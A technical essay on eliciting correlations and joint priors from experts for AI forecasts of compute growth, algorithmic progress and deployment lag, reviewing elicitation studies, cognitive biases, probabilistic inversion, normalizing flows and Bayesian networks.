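People can easily give an impossible probability without noticing. Suppose an interviewer asks for the chance that compute growth and algorithmic progress both fall below their 70th percentiles. Each has a 30% chance of landing above, so the chance that at least one does is at most 60%, and the answer must be at least 40%. If the interviewer instead asks how likely algorithmic progress is to fall below its 70th percentile given that compute growth does, the lowest possible answer is 40/70, or 57%. An expert who has no idea and says "fifty-fifty" has therefore given an impossible answer. The answer that expresses independence is 70%. Asking for a rank correlation between the two quantities avoids this problem, because every value from -1 to 1 is possible.

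### Asking how far an estimate would move

A different kind of question may do better still. Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010), in *Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models*, wanted a method for work on the reliability of British defence equipment. They describe four ways to find the dependence between two quantities X and Y (Werner and colleagues count five):

- **Stated correlation.** The expert gives the number.
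- **Direct calculation.** The expert says how far the estimate of Y would move if the estimate of X rose by a given amount, then how uncertain Y would remain if X were known exactly.
- **Adjusted expectation.** The expert imagines learning Y and revises the estimate of X.
- **Adjusted uncertainty.** The expert imagines learning Y and says how much uncertainty about X would remain.

The participants, who knew basic statistics, judged the life expectancy of men and women in the same country, the height and weight of male students, and the times to failure of vehicles. According to Werner and colleagues, direct calculation was the most accurate method. Stated correlations and adjusted expectations hardly differed from each other. Adjusted uncertainty was less accurate and was the only method that produced incoherent answers. It also led far more often to a zero or negative correlation, although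 every pair was positively correlated.

The arithmetic suggests why adjusted uncertainty did badly. For jointly normal quantities, learning one of them multiplies the standard deviation of the other by √(1 - ρ²). A correlation of 0.31 therefore reduces the standard deviation by only 5%, and a correlation of 0.59 by 19%. Few people could tell whether a piece of news would reduce their uncertainty by 5% or not at all, yet that difference changes the implied correlation from 0.31 to zero. If an expert says the news would increase their uncertainty, no real correlation fits the answer. Direct calculation is less sensitive to small errors because the shift in the estimate is proportional to the correlation.

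These results weaken the case for stated correlations. Werner and colleagues cite three studies as finding them more accurate than other forms, but only the experiments by Clemen and colleagues clearly found this. In the Babson pilot the three methods tied, and in the defence study direct calculation was the most accurate.

Researchers can also avoid asking about dependence altogether. In *Assessing Joint Distributions with Isoprobability Contours*, subjects made a series of choices between combinations of height and weight. These choices traced out the median contour, the combinations for which there is a 50% chance that a person falls below both values. The dependence can be read from the point on the contour where height and weight are at the same percentile. That percentile is the 50th for perfect positive dependence, the 71st for independence and the 75th for perfect negative dependence.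 Because the whole range of negative dependence lies within four percentile points, the median contour would be a poor way to ask about a correlation that might be negative.

### When people have the data in front of them

Much of the psychological evidence comes from testing how well people summarise data they have just seen. In six experiments, *Intuitive covariation estimation* (Malmi, 1986) presented people with a series of paired items, such as numbers or lines of different lengths, and asked how strongly and in which direction they varied together. An AI forecaster has no such series to summarise, so it needs a different skill.

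Studies with scatterplots have a similar limitation, and reviewers disagree about what they found. Werner and colleagues cite 1982 work by Gokhale and Press as concluding that even trained statisticians have difficulty stating the correlation in a plot, but Clemen and Reilly cite the same work as showing that people with statistical training can do so reasonably accurately. Werner and colleagues place Kunda and Nisbett's 1986 study among those that found concordance questions reasonably accurate when there is a population to draw from, and stress that the expert must know that population well.

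Meyer, Taieb and Flascher concluded in 1997 that people judge the correlation in a scatterplot by how far the points stray from a perfect relationship. If so, they should find weak and moderate correlations hard to tell apart, because the scatter around the line is proportional to √(1 - ρ²). With a correlation of 0.31, the scatter is still about 95% as wide as with no correlation. Asking experts to approve a plot of simulated pairs, as the SHELF copula method does, would then probably catch only large errors.

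Having a week to study the data does not guarantee that people will judge dependence accurately. *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts* (Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm, 2014) describes an exercise in Delft in December 2011 with nine graduate students trained in statistics and five researchers. The variables were sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and the concentration of fine particles in the air at a site in Alabama. The participants received two large simulated datasets a week before a half-day workshop. One came from a model fitted to real measurements, and the other from a model with altered correlations, including a negative one.

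Each participant used one of two methods for the first dataset and the other for the second. In one method, participants estimated a rank correlation and then the ratios of other correlations to it. In the other, they estimated conditional exceedance probabilities, adding conditions as they went. For the longest question, they estimated how often particle levels were above their median when emissions from all five groups of power stations were above their own medians.

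The average error was 0.23 for correlations and ratios on the realistic data, and between 0.43 and 0.49 in the other three cases. The same method therefore had about half the error on data that made physical sense as on data that did not. Participants may have relied on their expectations about air pollution as much as on the data, although a different group of seven people judged each case. The advantage disappeared when Morales-Nápoles and colleagues compared each person's whole set of correlations with the true set. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), ratios averaged 0.52 on the realistic data and conditional probabilities averaged 0.49.

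The exercise also included a standard test of how well participants assess the uncertainty of single quantities. The best-calibrated person in one group was among the worst at judging dependence, with distances of 0.88 and over 0.9 on the two datasets. Fourteen participants are too few to establish whether the two skills are related, but for the purpose of choosing experts, a good record on separate forecasting questions looks like weak evidence that someone can judge how the answers depend on each other.

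### Biases and the errors they cause

*Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) lists eight biases that affect judgements of dependence. One is illusory correlation, in which people report a relationship because they already believe in it. Similarly, people give too much weight to cases in which two things happened together. An AI forecaster may remember the years when chips and algorithms both advanced quickly, and forget that years when only one of them did are just as informative. People also overestimate a conditional probability when they think the condition causes the outcome, so a forecaster with a vivid story about experiments driving algorithmic progress may make this error.

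People also often confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. Suppose there is a 2% chance that governments ban large training runs, a 90% chance of slow algorithmic progress if they do, and a 10% chance of slow progress overall. If progress turns out to be slow, the chance that there was a ban is 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 18%. An expert who mixes up the two probabilities is wrong by a factor of five. The two are equal when A and B are equally likely, so the confusion doesn't affect answers to questions that use the median of both quantities, or the fastest 5% of both.

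Confusing a joint probability with a conditional one is more dangerous. An expert who believes the correlation is 0.59 should answer 70% to the conditional exceedance question and 35% to the joint one. If the expert answers 35% to the conditional question, the conversion gives a correlation of -0.45, and the answer doesn't look wrong. The opposite mistake is easier to catch because 70% is impossible for the joint question.

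People also tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In the extreme form, called the conjunction fallacy, they rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Even a small overestimate implies a correlation. If an expert believes that compute growth and algorithmic progress are independent, but puts the chance of both falling below their medians at 30% instead of 25%, that answer implies a correlation of 0.31.

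When people give conditional quantiles, they regress too little towards the middle. Told that compute growth is at its 84th percentile, an expert may give the same percentile for algorithmic progress, which implies perfect correlation. Someone who believes in a correlation of 0.59 should expect about the 68th percentile. But people also often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires, which biases their answers in the opposite direction. The students at Babson also underestimated the two strongest correlations on average. An analyst therefore can't correct for these biases by shrinking or stretching every answer by a fixed amount.

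Correlation neglect means treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Suppose two analysts report that algorithmic progress has sped up, and either report alone would justify raising a probability from 50% to 75%. Together they justify 90% if they are independent, but still only 75% if the second analyst reused the first one's data. Correlation neglect can therefore make an expert's marginal distributions too narrow before anyone has asked about dependence.

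### What training and feedback achieve

Clemen and colleagues found that training in a method and experience with the variables both improved performance somewhat. Averaging one person's answers from several methods could also help.

Showing people their answers in a table may do more. Werner and colleagues report that Moskowitz and Sarin, in 1983, found that conditional probabilities were often incoherent, and that giving experts a joint probability table led to large improvements. The marginal probabilities fix the table's row and column totals, so when each quantity has two possible outcomes, one cell determines the other three. Suppose an expert gives very fast compute growth and very fast algorithmic progress a 10% chance each, and thinks the second is 60% likely if the first occurs. The table then shows a 6% chance of both, 4% of fast compute alone, 4% of fast algorithms alone and 86%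 of neither. The expert may not have realised that the original answers implied the 86%. A table is bound to make answers more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

Other remedies target particular biases. Werner and colleagues (2018) suggest asking for frequencies when people confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. The interviewer might say, "Imagine 100 futures in which compute grows very fast. In how many do algorithms also improve very fast?" Asking for frequencies has improved judgements of single quantities. For experts attached to one causal story, they suggest asking for alternative scenarios and recruiting people with different backgrounds. Clemen and Reilly recommend combining methods. The expert states a rank correlation, looks at a scatterplot simulated from it, and then considers whether the implied concordance probability seems right.

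### From populations to a single future

In each of these experiments, the researchers could compare people's answers with data. But a forecast of compute growth and algorithmic progress concerns a single future, so there is no known correct correlation to compare answers with.

The experiments therefore test both whether people know how two quantities are related and whether they can express that knowledge as a number. For AI forecasts, only the second ability can be tested before the outcomes are known. The average error of 0.24 can't be applied to these forecasts, and there is some reason to expect larger errors. The students made their largest errors on the weak relationship, and experience with the variables improved accuracy, but nobody has experience of an AI takeoff.

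Arithmetic errors should carry over to AI forecasts, since they don't depend on the subject. An AI expert is as likely as a business student to give an impossible joint probability, or to give a joint probability when asked for a conditional one. Adjusted uncertainty is unlikely to work better for AI than it did for vehicles.

It is much less clear that stated correlations would still be the most accurate for AI forecasts. Werner and colleagues attribute the method's success mainly to the participants' knowledge of statistics, which many AI forecasters share. But the business students may also have seen the correlation between two stock indices in a course and partly remembered it. An AI expert has to work out the correlation from beliefs about investment, experiments and the difficulty of research. That seems closer to the direct calculation that did best in the defence study, and Werner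 and colleagues also describe conditional medians as easy and reliable to judge. For AI, it is probably better to ask first how far an estimate would move, though this is an inference from small experiments in other fields.

None of these experiments, which predate today's language models, involved AI forecasters or measured how well people judge tail dependence. Giving the same questions to a language model would be easy, but the results for height and weight would be hard to interpret because the model may have read the answer. Pairs of AI statistics that nobody has published would be a fairer test for both people and models.

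An interviewer could test coherence without any data by asking AI forecasters for a rank correlation and, an hour later, for the conditional exceedance probability at the median. If the two answers implied very different correlations under a normal copula, either at least one answer did not reflect the forecaster's beliefs or the normal copula was the wrong choice.

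## Can predictions of observable outcomes reveal the joint prior?

Predictions of observable outcomes can reveal the joint prior if the expert predicts at least one outcome that depends on several parameters. Even then, a small error in the expert's stated uncertainty about that outcome causes a large error in the inferred correlation.

Predictive elicitation means asking experts about observable outcomes and fitting the prior that would imply their answers. It is attractive for AI forecasting because experts don't have to state a correlation. An expert may have no opinion on how compute growth and algorithmic progress are related but still have one on how capable AI will be in 2030. No published study appears to have tried this with AI forecasters, so the evidence comes from other fields and from simulated experts.

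### Running a forecast backwards

An ordinary forecast starts from a prior and calculates outcomes, while predictive elicitation starts from outcomes and searches for a prior. The workflow that Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows*, set out would look roughly like this for an AI model:

1. Choose outcomes that the model can simulate and the expert understands, such as the year in which AI first passes a certain test.
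2. Ask the expert for percentiles of each outcome, for example the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th.
3. Draw many parameter values from a candidate prior and run the model on each of them.
4. Compare the simulated percentiles with the expert's, and add up the mismatches into one number, the loss.
5. Adjust the candidate prior to reduce the loss, and repeat from step 3 until the loss stops falling.

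The simulated outcomes in step 3 approximate the prior predictive distribution, the distribution of observable outcomes that a model and its prior together imply:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

Here θ stands for the parameters and y for the outcome. The expert describes p(y), the model gives p(y | θ), and the prior p(θ) is unknown.

Many statisticians prefer to ask experts about observable outcomes instead of parameters, and *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023) describes a consensus in favour of doing so. Bockting and colleagues, however, think the better choice depends on the problem and the expert. In 1980, Kadane and colleagues developed an early version of the method for linear regression, in which experts gave percentiles of the outcome at chosen values of the explanatory variables.

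A regression line shows how such answers can contain information about dependence. If the line has intercept β₀ and slope β₁, and the noise around it has variance σ², the variance of the outcome at x is

Var(β₀) + σ² + 2x Cov(β₀, β₁) + x² Var(β₁).

The covariance, Cov(β₀, β₁), is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Its term grows in proportion to x and the last term in proportion to x², so predictions at three values of x are enough to separate them. But no number of such predictions can separate Var(β₀) from σ², because they appear only as a sum. Hypothetical data, which Kadane and colleagues also used, can separate these two. Suppose the expert is told that one outcome at x = 0 was surprisingly high. The forecast for a second outcome at x = 0 should rise only to the extent that the expert attributes the surprise to the intercept rather than the noise.

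### Coefficients that nobody could judge

Nuclear-safety researchers developed a more general version, probabilistic inversion, for a joint study by the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study ran from 1990 to 1999 (Cooke and Goossens 1999, *Structured Expert Judgment*) and examined computer codes that predict the consequences of reactor accidents. Many of the codes' inputs were coefficients with no obvious physical meaning. Werner and colleagues write that experts refused to assess some of these coefficients directly, and that nobody published this motivation for the method at the time. *Processing Expert Judgements in Accident Consequence Modelling* (Cooke and Kraan 2000) presents the motivation as a project rule that experts should judge only quantities they could imagine measuring.

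One of the models describes how wide a radioactive plume becomes at a distance x downwind:

width = A × x^B.

In the model width = Ax^B, where x is distance, the units of A depend on the value of B, so asking an expert about A makes little sense. Kraan (2002), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics*, therefore uses the experts' percentiles for the width at five distances from 500 metres to 30 kilometres. The logarithm of the width is log A + B log x, which is a straight line in log x, so the spread of the answers at different distances contains information about how A and B depend on each other.

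This result would have been hard to get by asking the experts for it directly. A rough lognormal fit to the combined percentiles gives a correlation between log A and B of about 0.2 if x is in kilometres and about -0.55 if it is in metres, even though the beliefs about plumes are the same. The sign changes because A is the width at a distance of one unit, and one metre is far outside the range the experts considered. Similarly, the correlation between an AI trend's starting level and its growth rate depends on the year the forecaster counts from.

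A second example from Cooke and Kraan shows how much the recovered dependence can matter. Four coefficients describe how radioactive material moves through a root crop. The experts predicted the concentration in the edible part at harvest if the material had landed 15, 30, 60 or 90 days earlier, and inversion turned their answers into a joint distribution for the coefficients. For strontium landing 90 days before harvest, the 95th percentile of the simulated concentration was 223 times the 5th. When Cooke and Kraan kept the marginals but dropped the correlations, the ratio rose to almost 1,700.

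The inversion did not reproduce every answer. For caesium at 90 days, the experts' combined median was more than four times the median the fitted distribution implied. A gap like that may mean the model is wrong, the answers contradict each other, or the search for a prior stopped too early.

The predictions also could not show how the coefficients for caesium depended on those for strontium, because each prediction concerned only one element. The project had to ask separately for a conditional exceedance probability that linked the two. AI forecasters would face the same limit if every prediction depended on compute growth alone or on algorithmic progress alone, because fitting to those predictions could not recover the dependence between them.

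### One more prediction fixes the correlation

Statisticians call a prior non-identifiable when other priors imply the same predictions. Kraan's simplest example is a model whose only output is the difference between two parameters. If the expert is certain that the difference is zero, every joint distribution in which the two parameters are always equal matches that prediction, however their shared value is distributed.

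In the running example, the expert's beliefs about compute growth c and algorithmic progress a fit every correlation from -1 to 1. A belief about the total, c + a, removes this freedom. Rearranging the formula for the variance of a sum gives

ρ = (Var(c + a) - Var(c) - Var(a)) / (2 × SD(c) × SD(a)).

Suppose the true correlation in the expert's beliefs is 0.5. With standard deviations of 0.2 for c and a, the variance of the total is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.12, and its standard deviation is 0.35. An expert who states exactly that gives the interviewer the right correlation. Experts are rarely so exact, and the following table shows what happens when they are not:

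| Error in the stated standard deviations | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Total 10% too narrow | 0.22 |
| Total 10% too wide | 0.82 |
| c and a both 10% too narrow, total correct | 0.85 |
| All three too narrow by the same percentage | 0.50 |

Rounding alone can cause an error of this size. The expert's 80% interval for the total should run from 0.66 to 1.54 OOMs a year. Rounded to one decimal place, it becomes 0.7 to 1.5, and the implied correlation falls to 0.22. That error is a little larger than the typical error of about 0.24 when people state a correlation directly. If the stated spread is more than 15% too wide, no prior fits the answers, because the implied correlation exceeds 1.

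Equal overconfidence cancels out because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The correlation is then right, although the forecast is still too narrow. This helps if experts are overconfident by habit, but it helps less if they are more overconfident about the familiar quantity, which is probably compute, than about the total.

When the two standard deviations are equal, a small relative error e in the spread of the total shifts the correlation by about 2(1 + ρ)e, so the method is less sensitive to this error when the correlation is negative. If the true correlation is -0.5, 10% errors in either direction give -0.60 and -0.40. Averaging repeated judgements also helps in principle. The average of four judgements with independent 10% errors would have an error of about 5%, which gives correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 if the true value is 0.5. But four answers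 from the same person are unlikely to have independent errors.

### Which AI outcomes could play each part?

To ask about compute growth, the interviewer can again use the largest training run from 2027 to 2030. For algorithmic progress, the question could be how much compute a developer will need in 2030 to match the best model of 2027. Someone could measure the answers to both questions, if only roughly.

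The total is harder to elicit because nobody observes effective compute directly. Analysts calculate it from its two factors, and an expert may do the same. An expert who adds the tops of the two ranges together, and then the bottoms, gets a standard deviation of 0.4 for the total. The formula then gives a correlation of 1, which the expert never intended.

It would be better to ask about an effect of effective compute, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete half the time. If each OOM of effective compute lengthens the horizon by k OOMs, the horizon grows by k(c + a) OOMs a year, and dividing the expert's standard deviation for this growth by k gives the standard deviation of c + a. The analyst can estimate k from the expert's medians, since the median growth of the horizon should be k × 1.1. But the expert may be unsure about k as well. If that uncertainty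 has a standard deviation of 10% of k, an analyst who treats k as known will infer a correlation of 0.67 when the true correlation is 0.5.

Arrival dates have a similar problem. In the running example, the waiting time has a 10th percentile of 3.9 years and a 90th percentile of 9.1 if the correlation is 0.5, compared with 4.1 and 8.1 if the rates are independent. The correlation therefore mainly affects the 90th percentile. But an expert who believes the rates are independent, and is unsure whether the capability needs exactly 6 OOMs, would also give a 90th percentile of 9.1 years if the standard deviation of the requirement is 1.8. Only this expert's 10th percentile, 3.1 years instead of 3.9, shows that the extra uncertainty doesn't come from correlation. An interviewer who asked for only one percentile, or a modeller who fixed the requirement at 6, would report a correlation that the expert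 doesn't believe in.

Deployment lag may be the most promising case. The date of a capability, the lag and the date of wide use are all observable, and people already forecast the date of wide use. The same formula applies, with the two dates and the lag in place of the growth rates. Several arguments also suggest that the capability date and the lag are negatively correlated, and errors in the stated spread matter least when the correlation is negative.

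### More parameters, more predictions

Two parameters have one correlation between them, but ten have 45. The regression example suggests that we can find them all by asking for predictions in many circumstances that weight the parameters differently.

*Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues, 2020) presents a general method based on this idea. The interviewer divides the possible outcomes into ranges, and the expert gives a probability for each range. The method treats these probabilities as noisy measurements of the prior predictive distribution and searches a chosen family of priors for the one that makes the expert's answers most likely. The fit also produces a number for how closely any prior in that family can match the answers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, earlier predictive methods did not allow for imprecise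 answers or offer such a check.

They tested the recovery of dependence with a model of a yes-or-no outcome. The weights x describe the circumstances, μ contains the prior means of the parameters, and Σ contains their variances and covariances. The probability of "yes" is then

Φ(x'μ / √(1 + x'Σx)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal probability, x'μ is the weighted sum of the means, and x'Σx is the variance of the weighted sum of the parameters. Hartmann and colleagues did not give the method any correlations. A simulated expert gave noisy probabilities for between 3 and 80 sets of circumstances, and the estimate of Σ came closer to the truth as the number of sets grew. They conclude that about 15 sets are enough for priors with up to five or six parameters.

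That conclusion looks optimistic. A normal prior over six parameters has 27 unknown means, variances and covariances, and one over five has 20. Fifteen probabilities can't determine that many numbers on their own, so a good estimate from them must depend partly on the starting values or the search procedure. This objection doesn't apply with 30 or 80 sets.

A human expert would also struggle to state probabilities precisely enough to reveal the correlation. Suppose two parameters each have a prior variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and the weighted sum of their means is 1. Raising their correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the probability of "yes" from 72% to 69%, and few people could say which of these two numbers they believe.

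Hartmann and colleagues tried the method on five doctoral students in computer science, who predicted the heights of boys and men at four ages. The researchers used a model of human growth to turn these predictions into priors for the model's parameters. All five students were more comfortable with these questions than with questions about the parameters. The paper prints results for one student. The predictive method put adult height at 174.5 cm, against 174.6 cm in a fit to real data, and most other parameters were also closer than under direct questioning. One growth-rate parameter was much worse, at 3.3 instead of 1.2. The printed results compare the mean and variance of each parameter but not the correlations, so this small study supports predictive questions in general but doesn't show that people's predictions reveal dependence between parameters.

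### Learning the whole joint prior with a neural network

All of these calculations assume a family of priors, such as the normal. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner removed that assumption with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one through a series of reversible steps. If g is the function that turns the parameters θ back into the simple variables u, the density of the prior is

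p(θ) = p_U(g(θ)) × |det g′(θ)|,

where p_U is the density of the simple distribution and the determinant corrects for the stretching and squeezing along the way. The network can represent skewed marginals, curved relationships and tail dependence without anyone choosing a copula.

The inputs were five percentiles for each predicted outcome and the correlations between the parameters. The correlations had a squared-error loss. The loss for the percentiles was a squared maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are. The version used is, up to a constant, twice the average distance between a number in one set and a number in the other, minus the average distance within each set, so it is zero when the sets agree.

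Bockting and colleagues simulated the expert in all four of their tests. They chose a true prior, calculated the answers it implied, and trained the network 30 times from different random starting points. In the simplest test, which had two independent parameters, the 30 learned priors were almost the same. The other three tests used a regression model that compares three groups. In those tests, the learned priors for the differences between groups varied noticeably from run to run, even though the runs reproduced the expert's answers well.

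Only the last test included real dependence, with correlations of 0.3, -0.3 and -0.2. The network recovered the pattern, though the prior for one of the group differences still varied substantially between runs. Bockting and colleagues do not find this success surprising, because they had given the method the exact correlations, which they concede most experts could not reasonably supply. The test therefore shows that a flow can represent a dependence that is already known, but it does not show that predictions can reveal an unknown one.

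The predictions alone would not have been enough to recover the joint prior, as a calculation with their numbers shows. The average of the second group is β₀ + β₁, where β₀ is the average of the first group and β₁ is the difference. In the true prior these have standard deviations of 2.5 and 1.3 and a correlation of 0.3, so the variance of the second group's average is 6.25 + 1.69 + 1.95 = 9.89. A prior with a correlation of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.9 for β₁ gives the same variance, and so the same forecast for that group. The correlation between the two group differences is even harder to recover, since it has no effect on the forecast for any single group.

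Bockting and colleagues also used R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, because they could not separate uncertainty about the parameters from noise in the data with the group forecasts alone. Hypothetical data solve the same problem in the regression example.

#### The *elicito* package

Software now makes such fits fairly easy to run. *elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) describes a Python package in which users supply the model, the questions, the expert's answers and the loss. The package's built-in questions include one about the correlation between parameters.

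Their demonstration uses the same three-group regression, with invented answers in place of an interview. The inputs are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each group and for R², and the losses are the same as in the earlier tests. The first example assumes that the parameters are independent and that their priors belong to simple families, and five runs give almost the same prior. The second example replaces those families with a flow and adds zero as the answer for every correlation. The fitted priors match all the answers perfectly, including the zeros. The five runs still agree on the centre of each parameter's prior but differ substantially on its spread.

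So agreement between runs is weak evidence that the fitted prior matches the expert's beliefs. In the first example, the agreement came largely from restrictions the analyst had chosen. Disagreement is more informative, because it proves that the expert's answers do not fully determine the joint prior.

An AI forecaster could use the package without entering a correlation, because users can define their own outcomes. In the running example, the outcomes would be c, a and a measure of capability that depends on their total. The package adjusts the prior by gradient descent, so the model's output must change smoothly with its parameters. A simulation that reports the calendar year of a milestone would need a smooth approximation first.

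#### Comparing futures instead of describing them

Bockting and colleagues suggest that the method in *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) might help to fill the gap. The expert compares or ranks complete parameter settings by how likely they are, without stating any correlations. The method then fits the normalizing flow that best explains these choices, with an extra term that keeps the probability from collapsing onto a point or spreading without limit. The tests used simulated experts, one of them a large language model, so they do not show how well people make such comparisons.

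The running example shows how comparisons reveal a correlation. Take a future in which both growth rates are one standard deviation above their means, so c = 0.8 and a = 0.7. Compare it with futures in which c is t standard deviations above its mean and a is t below. If the expert's prior is normal and the two futures seem equally likely, then

ρ = (1 - t²) / (1 + t²).

An expert whose prior has a correlation of 0.5 finds the first future exactly as likely as one with c = 0.72 and a = 0.38, where t is 0.58. If the expert chooses c = 0.76 and a = 0.34 instead, the implied correlation is 0.22. The answer is about as sensitive to small errors as a judgement about the total.

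Comparisons of how likely two futures are don't reveal how uncertain the expert is overall, because doubling both standard deviations of a normal prior doesn't change which future is more likely. Percentiles of c and a reveal this overall uncertainty but not the correlation, so an interviewer who wants both would do well to ask for percentiles first and comparisons afterwards.

### How an algorithm picks one prior

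When many priors fit the expert's answers, the software still has to return one. Some analysts use regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that favours certain priors, for example by penalising large correlations. If the answers don't constrain ρ, this penalty alone determines the estimate of ρ, however little weight the analyst gives it.

Others choose the prior with maximum entropy, the most spread-out distribution that fits the answers. If the expert has described c and a only individually, this makes them independent, the same assumption a modeller would make without considering dependence.

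Probabilistic inversion uses a related principle. The analyst starts from a background distribution over the parameters and looks for the prior that fits the answers while staying as close to the background as possible. Closeness here means minimum relative information, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kraan proves that, under mild conditions, exactly one prior satisfies this:

new density = background density × (expert's density for the outcome / background's density for the outcome).

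The factor in brackets depends only on the outcome, so parameter settings that lead to the same outcome keep their relative weights from the background, whatever the expert predicts.

This can change even the sign of the correlation. Suppose the expert predicts only the total, with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the background makes c and a independent and normal with equal standard deviations. The rule changes the spread of c + a but not that of c - a, and the resulting correlation is

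ρ = (Var(c + a) - Var(c - a)) / (Var(c + a) + Var(c - a)).

If the background standard deviations are 0.2, the variance of c - a is 0.08 and the correlation is 0.2. If they are 0.3, the variance is 0.18 and the correlation is -0.2. The expert gave the same answer both times and may believe the correlation is 0.5.

More predictions reduce the influence of the background. Shi and Estep (2026), in *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, study an algorithm that reweights the distribution to match one outcome at a time, cycling through the outcomes until all of them fit. They prove that it converges under suitable conditions. In a simulation, up to 12 constraints on single quantities were enough to reconstruct the covariances of the parameters.

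In the running example, the algorithm could start from independent rates with the correct marginals and match c, a and c + a in turn. The correlation is 0.20 after the first cycle, 0.28 after the second and 0.33 after the third, and it keeps rising towards 0.5, so a forecaster who stopped early would underestimate it. Shi and Estep consider measured distributions, such as the early spread of COVID-19 across 113 US counties, but an expert's percentiles would be much rougher. Answers about many outcomes can also contradict each other, especially when one model feeds into another. In *Uncertainty modelling on coupled models using minimum information methods*, Bedford, Wilson and Daneshkhah address that problem for models of how radioactive material disperses and settles.

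Averaging the results of repeated runs, as Bockting and colleagues propose, does not avoid the choice. If half the runs give a correlation of 0.5 and half give -0.5, with the same marginals, the averaged prior has a correlation of zero. This looks like a belief that the parameters are unrelated, but no run produced that result and the expert never expressed that belief. Differences between runs also reflect how the network searches, so they don't measure the expert's uncertainty.

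All these rules are reasonable ways to finish a calculation, and a modeller who needs a prior soon has to use one of them. But each rule adds an assumption made by the analyst, and a forecast that depends on that assumption should not be attributed to the expert. Bockting and colleagues recommend showing the candidate priors to the expert and rejecting those that seem implausible. For the two candidates with correlations of 0.2 and -0.2, it would be enough to ask whether the expert would raise or lower the forecast for algorithmic progress if compute growth turned out faster than expected.

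## Can questions about common causes replace questions about correlation?

Questions about common causes can replace questions about correlation if the causes account for all the dependence the expert believes in. An expert who has no idea of the correlation between compute growth and algorithmic progress may still be able to say how fast each would be in an investment boom and in a slump. These are ordinary forecasts of one quantity at a time, and a correlation can be calculated from them. But this correlation leaves out anything else that links the two rates within a boom or within a slump.

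Werner and colleagues describe this approach as adding auxiliary variables whose uncertainty is easier to judge. Ideally, these variables are independent. In their example, someone who can't say how the costs of a project's activities depend on each other instead considers the outside conditions that affect them all.

### A boom and a slump

Suppose the expert in the running example thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely, and gives the mean growth rates in the first two rows below. The other rows follow if the two rates are normally distributed and independent within each case, and if each rate's total standard deviation is still 0.2.

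| | Boom | Slump | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth (OOMs a year) | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Algorithmic progress (OOMs a year) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Median wait for the capability | 4.4 years | 7.1 years | 5.5 years |
| Arrival within 4 years | 25% | 0.1% | 12% |
| More than 10 years | 0.03% | 13% | 6% |

In a boom, compute growth is on average 0.15 above its overall mean and algorithmic progress is 0.10 above. In a slump, both are below by the same amounts. The product of the two deviations is 0.015 in either case, so the covariance is 0.015, and dividing by 0.2 × 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.375. Nobody asked the expert for that number. For any cause that is either present or absent, with probability p of being present, the formula is

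ρ = p(1 - p) × D × E / (SD(c) × SD(a)),

where D and E are the differences the cause makes to the means of c and a.

The expert doesn't need to be precise about p. If the chance of a boom were 30% instead of 50%, the correlation would be 0.315. *Building Bayesian Networks* (Drużdżel, 2024) similarly advises against worrying too much about the precision of numerical probabilities. The two differences deserve more care because the formula multiplies them. An expert who overstates both by 20% raises the correlation to 0.54.

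The expert can also get the spread within each case wrong. As with the SHELF extension method, the conditional standard deviations have to be smaller than the overall 0.2. Here they are 0.13 for compute and 0.17 for algorithms. If the expert gives 0.2 for both, the overall standard deviations rise to 0.25 and 0.22, and the correlation falls to 0.27.

### A second cause, and deployment lag

Other causes add their own terms. The next table includes a chip-supply shock and strict regulation, each with a 20% chance, and gives the deployment lag a standard deviation of 2 years. The effects are illustrative, and each is the effect of one cause with the others held constant.

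| Cause | Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Deployment lag | Adds to correlation of compute and algorithms | Adds to correlation of compute and lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom instead of slump | +0.30 | +0.20 | -1 year | 0.375 | -0.19 |
| Chip-supply shock | -0.20 | +0.10 | none | -0.08 | 0 |
| Strict regulation | -0.20 | -0.10 | +3 years | 0.08 | -0.24 |
| All three | | | | 0.375 | -0.43 |

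Here the expert thinks that companies short of chips would spend the money on researchers, so the chip shock alone lowers the correlation between compute and algorithms from 0.375 to 0.295. If the expert instead thought that a lack of experiments would slow algorithms by 0.10, the correlation would rise to 0.455. In the table, regulation happens to cancel the chip shock's effect on this correlation, but it also makes the lag correlate with compute growth (-0.43) and algorithmic progress (-0.25).

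The simple addition works only if the causes are independent. Suppose strict regulation has a 30% chance in a boom and a 10% chance in a slump, because rapid progress alarms governments. Its overall chance is still 20%, but the correlation between compute and algorithms drops to 0.29, and the correlation between compute and lag weakens to -0.29. Forecasters then have to judge how the causes depend on each other, although "How likely is strict regulation if there is a boom?" is easier to answer than a question about correlation.

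### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network organises such questions. It is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes ("parents") to effects ("children"), without ever forming a loop. Each node without parents has a marginal distribution, and each of the others has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. For investment I with arrows to compute growth and algorithmic progress, the joint distribution is

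P(I, c, a) = P(I) × P(c | I) × P(a | I).

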